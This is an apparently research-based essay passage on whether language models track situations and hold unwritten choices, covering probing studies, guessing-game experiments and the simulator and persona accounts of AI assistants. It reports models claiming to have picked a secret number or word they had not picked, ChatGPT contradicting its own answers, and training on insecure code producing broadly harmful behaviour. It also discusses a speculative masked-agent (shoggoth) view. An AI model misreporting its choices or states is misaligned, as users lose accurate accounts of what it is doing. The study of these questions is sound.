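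One group of heads acts as the pointer. Oh and Demberg took these heads' attention pattern from a puzzle whose answer was the first object and used it in the original puzzle. The model's score for "rabbit", the first object in the original puzzle, rose by 6.8. Its score for "egg", the first object in the other puzzle, rose by only 0.3, so the heads had passed on the answer's position rather than its identity.

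Similar circuits appeared in Gemma 3 12B and two Llama models, but the details differed. In Gemma 3 12B, the pointer and the stored numbers matched each other, as the lookback account predicts. In the Llama models, changing the stored numbers had a much larger effect than changing the pointer. The evidence is stronger for the overall method than for any one version of the circuit.

The story about Anna's letter would also require a change to something the text doesn't name. On this account, the model would find the hall in two retrievals, as in the story about Carla's coffee. None of these studies tested a story like Anna's.

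### Could the record be spread out?

Tang and colleagues' main test looked for one vector that encodes all seven boxes, but a transformer doesn't need one, since later tokens can attend to the whole cache. It could store the current contents of each box at that box's last mention. Every box would then be up to date before the question, but the test would miss this because no single vector would encode all seven.

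The researchers also tested other positions. Probes at the full stop after the last change did worse than probes at the final "the", as did probes at the other words of the question. They also trained probes at the box number in each sentence, where a record of this kind should be, to read what that box contained so far. In CodeLlama, these probes found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. In a further test on CodeLlama, probes trained to find the effects of all the changes up to each sentence performed at about chance.

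A tidy record for each box therefore looks unlikely, but these results don't rule it out, because the probes for the contents read only the last layer. Tang and colleagues chose that layer because their other probes had worked best near the end of the network, but those probes read the word just before the answer. The last layer may be a poor place to look for information the model has stored for later, since the other studies found binding information mostly in the middle layers.

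An intervention would be better than a stronger probe on the whole cache. The probe could combine the evidence itself, as Liu notes of decoders that combine information across sentences, so its success wouldn't show that the model had done so. After the model has read Anna's story, one could block attention from the question to the first sentence, in which she puts the letter in her coat. A model that had already worked out that the letter is in the hall should still be able to answer, whereas one that works out the answer only when asked should fail.

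Oh and Demberg's results come closest to this, because the model still drew its answer from the sock's original mention after the swap. They suggest that the model did not keep a record with the sock copied to its new box, at least for models of this size and a single swap.

A weaker form of the objection is that the cache holds the original statements, the marks on removed objects and the rules for swaps, which together determine the answer. That is very likely true, but it is compatible with assembly on demand, since these are the materials from which the answer would be assembled.

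### Short texts and older models

All of these texts are short and formulaic, and most contain only statements about where things are or who likes what. The filler sentences in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments contain nothing a reader would need to keep track of. Drożdż and Heilbron note that the 2024 circuit comes from puzzles in which nothing changes, and that finding machinery for combining changes inside a transformer doesn't show that this machinery plays a part in understanding language. The same caution applies to the newer circuits. In a real story, a letter's location may matter to someone, and keeping track of it might be more useful to a model.

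The two studies of changing situations used models released in 2025 or earlier, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, although Prakash and colleagues also tested a 405-billion-parameter model on the stories about beliefs. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, and nobody has published a comparable study of them. The models in the two studies also had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps partly because the mark at the box number fades as the text gets longer, and writing down intermediate states shortens the distance.

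Their models weren't good at the puzzles either. Under the conditions of the probing experiments, Llama 3.1 70B gave the complete contents of a box between 26% and 56% of the time, depending on how many changes had affected it. Two solved examples in the prompt raised this to between 57% and 91%. A model might keep a record only when it does the task well, so the whole-world probes would be worth repeating with the examples included. Solved examples may also change how a model does the task. With two in the prompt, the effect of a removal on neighbouring boxes largely disappeared in CodeLlama, but not in Gemma 2 9B.

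### Retrieval in readers and in transformers

Oh and Demberg compare updating at the swap with mental simulation, which they trace to Johnson-Laird's work on how people understand language. But human readers often don't simulate that much. Lookbacks are closer in outline to memory-based accounts of reading, according to which the mention of a desk reminded readers of the captain's unfinished inventory.

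People and models also make some similar mistakes. People took longer to confirm that a potted palm was in the hotel if they had also learned that the museum had one, and models confuse two pills in different boxes. Information that is no longer true causes trouble for both. In some experiments, readers still slowed down when they read about Mary's cheeseburger after the story had explained it, and models have to suppress outdated information about a jar that is still in their cache.

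In memory-based accounts of reading, a cue works because its content resembles the earlier passage, so a different desk might not have reminded anyone of the inventory. A model can instead use a pointer as abstract as "the second pair", and labels taken from texts about shapes work in texts about countries. The model's retrieval therefore depends less on a chance reminder, but it also produces errors that readers are unlikely to make, such as naming the neighbour of the right item in a list.

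The experiments also differ in what triggers retrieval. Nobody asked readers of the captain's story about the inventory, and they either thought of it while reading on or didn't. Nearly all the interventions on models examine what happens after a question has made clear which fact is needed. A closer comparison would give a model the captain's story, with and without the desk, and ask no question. It would then measure the model's surprisal at the start of his leave and its attention to the inventory.

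## Guessing games: does a model hold a choice it has not written down?

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A language model can play the first role. It writes that it has thought of something, answers the questions, and names an object if the user gives up. In *Role play with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds pointed out that if the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits its earlier answers just as well.

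Suppose the model has answered that its object is made of metal, fits in a pocket and is in most homes. It may then name a key in one run and a coin in the next, even though the preceding conversation is identical. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model had not chosen either object and was maintaining many possible characters at once.

Anna's story implies where the letter is, so a model can work out the same answer in every run, but nothing in the twenty-questions dialogue implies that the hidden object is a key. A model could therefore follow stories perfectly and still play the game without having chosen an object.

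### Where the choice could be

At each turn, the model has its weights, the conversation so far, and the key-value cache, which the weights and conversation fully determine. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, add that randomness enters only when the program picks a token. So after exactly the same words, a model can think of a key in one game and a coin in another only if it writes the choice down somewhere.

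A choice that isn't random could survive without being written. If a certain opening request always led a model to select a key, the cache could hold "key" from the point where the model wrote that it had thought of something, and later tokens could attend to it. Every rerun would then end with the key. The design of a transformer doesn't rule this out, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

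### Ten questions that should get one yes

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with numbers in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*. Their prompt asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and included a reply in which the model confirmed that it had. For each number from 1 to 10, they then asked 200 times whether that was the number, starting from this same prompt each time.

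If the model has chosen a number and answers honestly, exactly one of the ten questions should get a "yes" in any given run. Write $p_n$ for the share of "yes" answers to the question about $n$. Whatever numbers the model prefers, the shares should satisfy

$$
\sum_{n=1}^{10} p_n = 1.
$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 never answered yes for any number. "No" is the more likely answer to each question on its own, so a model can give ten plausible answers that can't all be true.

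Two models came close to 1, Llama 3.1 8B with 0.98 and one version of GPT-4o with 1.085. That doesn't show that they had chosen a number, because a model that said yes at random one time in ten would also reach 1. GPT-4o's result looks like a coincidence, since its sum changed with the range. For 1 to 3 the sum was 2.18, which means it said yes to each number about 73% of the time on average. For 1 to 20 the sum was 0.08, and for 1 to 30 it was 0.

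When models did say yes, it was often to 7. Some may therefore have something like a fixed preference for it, though most didn't say yes to it reliably. This preference also makes the results of another experiment harder to interpret. In that experiment, a mathematical trick, the model is asked to think of four numbers and rearrange them without writing them down, following steps that guarantee two will match at the end. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 39% of its trials correct, but the answer was 7 in 48 of its 59 successes, and a model can pass the test just by saying 7 twice.

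The reasoning models' low scores in the number game mean less than they seem to, because Huang and colleagues supplied the reply confirming that the model had chosen a number. The models so had no chance to write one in their hidden reasoning beforehand.

Huang and colleagues also asked two models to imagine an object and compare it with others, for example by saying whether it was heavier than an elephant. Each game had up to 250 questions about volume, length, weight, density and hardness. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, most often after 20 to 30 questions. GPT-4o finished 27 of its 200 games without a contradiction, and in the rest it most often failed after 30 to 40 questions. A person with a particular object in mind can answer each question by thinking about the object, but a model without one has to check each answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder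 as the list grows.

### A target that keeps changing

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten numbers or ten objects and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked it questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the dialogue and, in the copy, asked the first model which item it had selected. The main game continued without that question, so the answer couldn't influence later turns.

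The table shows the results for numbers, without reasoning. A different model judged whether the answers in the main game contradicted one another.

| Model | Turns at which the named number changed | Dialogues with at least one change | Dialogues with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 100% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 100% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 0% |

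Across all models and both games, including the versions with reasoning, between 94% and 100% of dialogues had at least one change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number every time, yet the judge found no contradiction in its answers. For the models in the table, Luo and colleagues used settings that always pick the most likely token, so the named number changed because the dialogue had grown, not by chance.

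Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal beliefs. But their "probe" is a question they asked the model, and they didn't examine its activations. The model may make up a number only when asked, in which case it had no earlier belief to drift from.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) supports this interpretation with a comparison. When two models were told to choose secretly among ten options, their later answers were spread across all ten. In another condition, a program picked an option at random and put it into the model's context. Both models then named that option in all 160 cases, with about 99.9% of the probability on it. So the models can report a choice when there is one, and their changing answers in the first condition suggest that they had not made one.

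Training a model to give a steadier answer doesn't necessarily make it hold a choice that guides its other answers. Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its answers to the probe close to its first one. The share of turns on which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every dialogue. It had learned to name the same number more often, but not to answer the other player's questions as if it had chosen that number.

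### GALAXY or JUNGLE

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that no model restricted to the visible conversation can play such games properly. In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter, and the other guesses letters. The first player's replies must all be correct for one fixed word, and the conversation must leave more than one word possible until the game's own rules narrow the options down.

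Say the model has shown six blanks, and the user asks whether there is an A. Write $H$ for the conversation so far, $x$ for the question, and $R(s, H, x)$ for the reply the rules require if the secret word is $s$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. GALAXY and JUNGLE both have six letters, so both are compatible with $H$.
2. The rules require different replies, since $R(\text{GALAXY}, H, x)$ is "yes" and $R(\text{JUNGLE}, H, x)$ is "no".
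3. The model draws its reply from probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid H, x)$, which depend only on the conversation and the question. They are the same whichever word it is supposed to have chosen.
4. To be correct for GALAXY, the model must say yes with probability 1. To be correct for JUNGLE, it must say yes with probability 0. It can't do both.

A model could avoid this problem by writing the word into the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret. Answering at random doesn't help either, because each answer has the same probability in both cases.

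The argument assumes that either word could have been the secret after the same conversation. If a model always chose GALAXY when asked in those words, it could meet both requirements, because its weights would supply the word and the user would still have many words to consider. Baldelli and colleagues state their theorem for every model restricted to the conversation, which is too strong, but it does hold when the model could have chosen a different word.

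A November 2025 test of three commercial chat assistants produced a real case with these two words. Gemini 3 showed a summary of its hidden reasoning, in which it chose GALAXY. When the user asked about the letter A in the next turn, the new summary referred to JUNGLE, and Gemini answered that there was no A. Gemini had written its first choice in its reasoning, but evidently didn't use it when answering.

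### What private notes change

Baldelli and colleagues also tested whether notes hidden from the user solve the problem. They played four turns of Hangman with a model, then copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked about five candidates, including that word, all consistent with the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four.

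In a second game, the model plays a patient with a secret illness and a medical student asks about symptoms. The table gives the range of scores for four open models, each of which played 50 games under each condition.

| What the model can read | Hangman | Patient with an illness |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and retrieved memories of it | 0–14% | 0–50% |
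| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Scores of 2–12% are about what guessing would give. A model that independently said yes to each candidate one time in five would pass 8% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.08$). The retrieved memories seldom helped because they recorded what the players had said, such as which letters the user had guessed, and didn't include the secret word. Qwen3 32B did badly as the patient even with notes because it often gave the illness away, which counted as a failure.

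The note was usually under 100 tokens, while keeping all the earlier reasoning took about ten times as much text. With either method, the choice is in text the model can read, not only in its activations.

Whether a chat assistant has such notes depends on the product. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that earlier Claude models lost their reasoning between turns, while newer ones keep it by default. OpenAI lets developers keep its models' reasoning. In late 2026, the same model may therefore play Hangman well in one product and badly in another.

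### An honest-looking host without a secret

The impossibility argument shows that a model without notes can't be committed to a randomly chosen word, but it doesn't show that the model must contradict itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag demonstrate this distinction with Bulls and Cows, a game in which one player chooses a five-digit number with no repeated digit. After each guess, that player says how many of the guessed digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place.

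There are 27,216 possible numbers, and each answer rules some of them out. On each turn, a host with no secret could draw a random number from those that still fit, score the guess against it, and discard it, without ever contradicting itself. In the simulations, the other player needed an average of 5.92 guesses, the same as against a host with a real secret, and no pattern in the answers could have revealed whether the host had one.

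Training on text may push a model towards playing this way. When a model is trained on the transcript of a game between people, it has no access to the number the first player chose, so it predicts best by spreading its probabilities over all the numbers that fit the answers so far. Putting all the probability on one number would make its predictions worse whenever the player had chosen another.

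But checking every earlier answer at every turn is hard. A simulated host that did so correctly on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and one that ignored the earlier answers contradicted itself in 79% of games by the fifth turn. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode, which said each time that it had picked a number. It contradicted itself in all five, and the first contradiction came between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when they guessed 73685 next, ChatGPT replied that two digits were right.

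When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave a number in four of the five games and said in the other that it had forgotten. Each of the four numbers conflicted with at least four of the answers it had given in that game, and one conflicted with all eight. Scoring guesses is easy to get wrong, so an occasional conflict wouldn't mean that ChatGPT had no number, but eight conflicts out of eight are hard to explain as scoring mistakes. Still, five games in one language on one account is a small sample. Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest having a separate program pick the number, score the guesses, and publish a coded fingerprint of the number at the start so that the user can check it afterwards.

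### Thinking about aquariums

Experiments on activations show that a model can keep something in mind without writing it, though the games might suggest otherwise. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They compared the activations during the sentence with a vector for the word. The activations represented the word more strongly when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, this representation faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote.

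Every Claude model in the study showed the basic effect. It also appears in open models with fewer than a billion parameters, which suggests that the mechanism is fairly simple. The instruction may just mark the word so that attention keeps picking it up.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that a model can also calculate this way. They looked for patterns in its activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "nine" appeared in the middle layers, and then the pattern for "seven" appeared in later layers.

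These examples don't involve a hidden choice, because the instruction names aquariums and the sum has only one answer. Gurnee and colleagues came closer by telling the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, its activations contained the pattern for "soccer", and replacing that pattern with the one for "rugby" made it answer "rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

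The pattern therefore helps to determine the answer, but it may have formed only as the model was about to give it. Gurnee and colleagues read the activations at the colon just before the name and made the swap at every position at once, so neither step shows when the model settled on soccer. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gives some evidence that such choices form late. It studied models whose source documents supported two different answers. In a Qwen model, a probe identified almost perfectly which document the model was following while it formed its answer, but probes at the end of the prompt did much worse.

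An unwritten thought can affect a later turn, at least when researchers insert it. In another of the Anthropic experiments, the model was asked to say the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but the researchers replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When they asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. If they added the vector for "bread" to its activations before the reply, it was more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the vector during the later question didn't have a similar effect, so the model must have drawn on activations from the earlier turn.

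This is good evidence that the cache can carry an unwritten thought from one turn to the next. No one has yet tested whether a model will store its own choice there. Researchers could tell a model to think of a sport, discuss something else with it for several turns, and then ask which sport it chose. If swapping "soccer" for "rugby" only in the first turn changed the answer, the model would have held a choice throughout.

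### People misreport their choices too

People aren't always reliable about their choices either. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache cite choice blindness experiments as one of several cases in which people invent accounts of their own mental processes. In the best known experiment, people picked which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the photograph of the other. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

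A model that misreports its inner states may therefore still have them. But the people in that experiment had made a choice before they described it wrongly. In the number games, the evidence suggests that a model without notes has not made a choice when it says it has.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a note. Many people who think of a number say it to themselves, and they may repeat it during the game. A model that writes a number in its hidden reasoning and can read it in later turns is doing something similar. A person is more likely than that model to forget the number, or to change it halfway through because another one is easier to answer questions about. Nobody can rerun a person's game from the moment before the reveal, so we don't know how often they would name the same number.

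## The simulator account and the persona account of who is acting

When a chat assistant without notes says it has thought of a number, the underlying model has usually not chosen one. Whether the statement is a lie, a mistake or a line of dialogue depends on who is speaking. On the simulator account, the model generates characters but is not itself an agent. It wrote the sentence because a person playing the game would say it. On the persona account, the traits of one trained character best explain what an assistant does. That character could be honest and still say it has a number when the model producing its words has not chosen one. The two accounts require the model to store different things.

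### An engine for characters

Beckmann and Butlin trace the simulator account to a writer known as janus and to work on role play by Shanahan and colleagues. Its supporters compare the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who passes an exam and one who fails it. A student's failure is therefore no evidence of a defect in the laws. Similarly, a model that writes an ignorant remark for an ignorant character may be able to do much better. On this account, knowledge and aims belong to the characters, and the model would generate a character with the opposite aims just as readily.

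*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy example to show how a model could learn to do this. In the example, an encyclopedia has equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets conflict. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes, so most articles are consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

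Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles without telling it who had written which. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. The network had learned to stick to one author within an article, although nothing in it had chosen an author beforehand. An ideal reader who has seen the statements $x_1, \dots, x_k$ would give author type $a$ the probability

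$$
P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_k) = \frac{P(a)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_i \mid a)}{\sum_b P(b)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_i \mid b)}.
$$

Suppose the A and B sets are the same size and share no statements. An A-type author is then twice as likely as an O-type author to write any given statement from the A set. After one such statement, the author is A-type with probability 2/3. After $k$ in a row, the probability is $1/(1+2^{-k})$, which is 80% for two statements and 97% for five. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this narrowing with the game of twenty questions, where each answer leaves fewer possible characters.

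A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. If each token stands for one statement and the sets don't overlap, 98% is the best possible accuracy, since one in 16 O-type authors will draw all five statements from the same set by chance. The network also used this information. When Andreas started it in the average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time.

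Andreas argues that larger models do something similar. While predicting a text, they sometimes partly represent the beliefs, desires and intentions of its writer, and this representation affects what they write next. His clearest real example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. The network never saw the star ratings, but the value of one unit predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas adds that we shouldn't expect a model as a whole to believe anything about a question on which the writers of its training text disagreed.

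However, both networks were recurrent. A recurrent network can't look back at earlier text, so it has to carry information about the author in its state. A transformer can look back, so it could infer the author again at every word. The two experiments therefore show that a network can represent an author, but not that a transformer keeps a running record of one.

### The Assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from the same idea and ask what post-training adds. In their view, a base model can generate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. People who use a chat assistant mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

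According to the persona account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the examples show it putting security holes into code when nobody has asked for them. A malicious character would be more likely to do that than a helpful one, and models trained on such examples also behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. If the user in the examples asks for insecure code, the same code is no longer a sign of malice, and the broader harm doesn't appear. This is good evidence for the persona account, because the code is the same in both cases and only what it implies about the character has changed.

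According to Marks and colleagues, a language model must maintain "a psychological model" of the Assistant to simulate it, including its traits, goals and beliefs. The traits come from post-training, so they are in the weights and available in every conversation. In psychologists' terms, they are closer to a schema than to a situation model, and a language model could produce an Assistant with consistent traits without representing where Anna's letter is. But the Assistant also needs beliefs about the current conversation, such as what it has already told the user, and those have to come from the text.

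The persona account explains assistants that contradict themselves less well. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologised and said that it does. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model represents the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "no" to such questions, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. That may be right, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support and strange behaviour counts as a poor performance of a human-like character. The account's predictions about training are a better test of it than any single reply.

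### Other places where the aims could be

If the persona account were complete, knowing the Assistant's character would be enough to predict what an assistant does. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it is, and they describe several alternatives:

- **Operating system.** The model has no aims of its own. It runs the Assistant much as the laws of physics run people.
- **Shoggoth.** The model is an alien agent, named after a fictional monster, and the Assistant is its mask. It could take the mask off.
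- **Router.** A simple mechanism from post-training selects which character speaks.
- **Actor.** A second human-like character is playing the Assistant, and may or may not play it faithfully.
- **Author or narrative.** The Assistant is part of a story that is heading somewhere. It may be sincerely helpful now and turn corrupt later, without intending to.

The router is the least familiar of these. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can generate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to give knowledgeable answers but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would mislead the user even though neither character ever lies.

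What a model would have to store differs from view to view. Marks and colleagues don't list these requirements, but their descriptions imply them:

| View | Where the aims are | What the model has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | in the characters | the characters' traits, and enough of the text to continue it |
| Shoggoth | in the model | its own aims, whichever character is speaking |
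| Router | partly in the choice of character | the characters' traits, and a rule for switching |
| Actor | in a character behind the Assistant | the traits of both characters |
| Author or narrative | in an imagined author or in the plot | where the story is going |

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model continued the text as though it came from the middle of a computer file. An agent with aims of its own should show some sign of them outside a chat too, so this result counts against the stronger versions of the shoggoth view.

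In the other observation, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, and the model has to continue the message from the point where the coin lands. Heads means the Assistant gets a probability puzzle, the kind of task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails means it has to help poison a city's water supply. Sonnet wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 versions of the message, while the base model usually split about evenly between heads and tails.

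A pure simulator should also have given each side a probability of about half, since the words are the user's and the coin is fair. The strictest simulator account is therefore wrong about this post-trained model. The result doesn't show which of the other views is right. As Marks and colleagues point out, the model itself may share the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters.

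The guessing games are relevant to the narrative view because a plot twist that the text doesn't reveal is like a secret number. Unless a given opening always leads the model to the same twist, it has to write the twist down to keep it for the next chapter.

### Does a simulator need a running world?

The interventions on models suggest that the models work out much of a situation only when a question requires it. There is a good case that a model that works this way doesn't simulate anything. A weather simulation stores the state of a whole region and calculates each hour from the one before, including in places that nobody will look at. But Gemma 2 9B seems to have named the sock in Box R without representing it as being there. Larger models treated a pill as gone from one box because someone had emptied another, which no simulation of boxes and pills would do.

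Models also can't always predict a text by simulating the person who wrote it. Suppose a document gives a very large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer probably started with the two primes and multiplied them. But the product comes first in the text, so the model has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder than multiplying them.

The best reply is that the simulation is the text itself. The text is the state and the model is the rule that extends it, so the model needs no second copy of the world inside it. Working out details only when they are needed needn't change the result either. A computer game could save only the player's actions and replay them whenever the player opened a drawer. The player would find the same things in the drawer as in a game that stored its contents all along. Andreas makes a similar point about authors. The model isn't committed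 to any particular beliefs at the start, but the context comes to constrain them, and this affects the rest of the text in the same way as an initial commitment would.

This reply succeeds only by making the claim very weak. If a rule for continuing text is enough, then a transformer that has learned only which word tends to follow which is also a simulator, and we can't learn whether a model represents Anna's letter by calling it one. The computer game is the more useful comparison, because a replay can be right or wrong. A model that assembles the situation on demand could reasonably count as simulating it to the extent that its answers match those of a running record. On simple puzzles they often do, but the vanishing pill shows that they can differ.

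The persona account depends less on whether language models build situation models, since the Assistant's traits don't have to be updated with each sentence. A model could lose track of every box and still be patient and polite.

### Vancouver, Virginia, Texas

Neither account settles whether the character a user talks to at the end of a conversation is the same one that was there at the start. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) sets out Birch's reasons for calling this continuity an illusion. Each step in the conversation is processed separately, and data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might handle three successive steps. In Birch's view, only the written record connects the steps, much as clinical notes connect a doctor with the colleague who takes over a patient.

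Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward information it hasn't written. Their best example comes from an earlier study of Claude. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin compare this feature to an intention.

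The plan would survive a move to another server halfway through the line, because the same model would rebuild it from the transcript. If a different model takes over, it may plan a different ending, such as "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a conversation that changes models involves a succession of minds.

The model can rebuild the plan because the transcript and the weights determine every choice in the cache, and Birch's argument is right on this point. The cache only stores work the model has already done on the transcript, such as choosing a rhyme.

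Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether a character persists in this way. They used a conversation that gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to take on a character they call Aura, which describes itself as conscious. They then edited the cache, shifting the stored vectors for the model's own earlier words by about 15% towards the Assistant, without changing the transcript. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. A second model rated the answers to twelve other questions on a scale from 0 for the Assistant to 9 for Aura, and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

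This is preliminary work with one model and one conversation, but it is direct evidence against the idea that only the written record matters. Another of their tests suggests that the character isn't continuously active. When they held the model's replies close to the Assistant, its activations while reading the user's messages were nearly the same as when they let it drift towards Aura. The model seems to represent the user during the user's turn and recover its own character from the cache when it starts to write, which is closer to assembling the character on demand than to maintaining it continuously.

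Beckmann and Butlin leave open how many minds there are when the Assistant turns into Aura. They consider counting two because the Assistant and Aura have such different values, but Aura can still draw on beliefs and plans that the model formed as the Assistant.

### What the connections carry

Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links in Llama 3 70B, but this is little evidence about whether it maintains a situation model, because the count measures how much a model could carry forward rather than what it does carry. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 attention heads in each of 12 layers, which gives it 14,400 links by the same count at the same point in a text, yet which item Mary had found at the store often made no difference to the continuation it chose.

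The contents are better evidence, but they fall short of a situation model. The "rabbit" plan concerns the next few words, and the stored character is a set of traits that may stay much the same for a whole conversation. The box experiments also found no clear sign of an up-to-date picture of all the boxes. Beckmann and Butlin's evidence doesn't show that such a picture exists, though their reply to Birch doesn't depend on one, because a plan and a character are already more than a transcript.

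Researchers could use the same method to look for one. They could take a long conversation in which the user's passport is in a bag and the bag ends up in a taxi, then edit only the vectors at the later sentences to fit a bag left at the hotel. If the model then placed the passport at the hotel many turns later, it would be using a stored conclusion rather than going back to the original sentences.

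### A volleyball and a pirate

Keeling and Street argue, contrary to Birch, that the character's mind exists in the conversation, which the user and one or more models sustain together. In *The Princess Bride*, the Dread Pirate Roberts is a role that one man passes to the next. Several models could likewise take turns being one character if each could continue it faithfully. So Keeling and Street need not count a change of model as a new mind, even when Beckmann and Butlin would.

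Keeling and Street base their case on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. On this view, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets us predict its behaviour more efficiently than a lower-level description would. They ask what follows from this idea without defending it, and they leave aside whether characters are conscious.

They start with Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck befriends on a desert island in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him and both tried to predict what Wilson would do, nothing would make their predictions agree, because the ball does nothing by itself. A chatbot's character does respond, so two users who disagree about whether it will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

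A character can answer back without having a mind of its own. Suppose Roberta plays a ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons and Callum plays a bard. We can predict the game well from the queen's desires, but we can predict it equally well from Roberta's desires and her idea of the queen, which also explain what happens when she steps out of the role. Keeling and Street conclude that the game involves two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, rather than four. They think a chatbot's character is different because no one like Roberta is playing it. Several models may produce one conversation, and a model that continues a request for a poem as if it were text in a computer file doesn't seem to have a psychology of its own.

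The comparison with Roberta may count against Keeling and Street. One reason to prefer Roberta to the queen was that she also explains the breaks in character, and models break character too. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 the single word "prompt" in curly brackets, and it replied with many lines of Python. This reply makes no sense coming from a helpful assistant, but it does if the model took the message for part of a program and continued it. Text prediction therefore explains more cases than the Assistant's psychology does. Keeling and Street could answer that nobody can use text prediction to work out what an assistant will say next in an ordinary conversation, which is a good answer for most purposes. They accept that a character defined only by the instruction "You are a pirate" may not need a psychological explanation.

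Their view requires much less of the model than keeping a running record. If a user complains that the Assistant is condescending, and the Assistant is later quicker to apologise, the complaint has had the right sort of effect, whether the model stored it or looked it up.

Hidden choices are harder for Keeling and Street to explain. A host in Bulls and Cows can play consistently without a secret number. Anyone who assumes that the host has one will correctly predict that its answers never conflict, so by the standard of real patterns, the host seems to have made a choice that it never made. Keeling and Street could reply that the behaviour to be predicted includes what the host would do if someone reran the game from the same point. It would then name a different number. That would answer the objection, but an ordinary user, who sees only one run of a conversation, often couldn't tell what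 a character has in mind.

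## Measurements of how stable a model's persona is

Researchers who can read a model's activations can measure how far it has moved from its usual character at each reply, across thousands of conversations. If the persona account is right, the model should mostly keep its trained character, whereas on the simulator account it should take on another character whenever the text calls for one.

### From consultant to ghost

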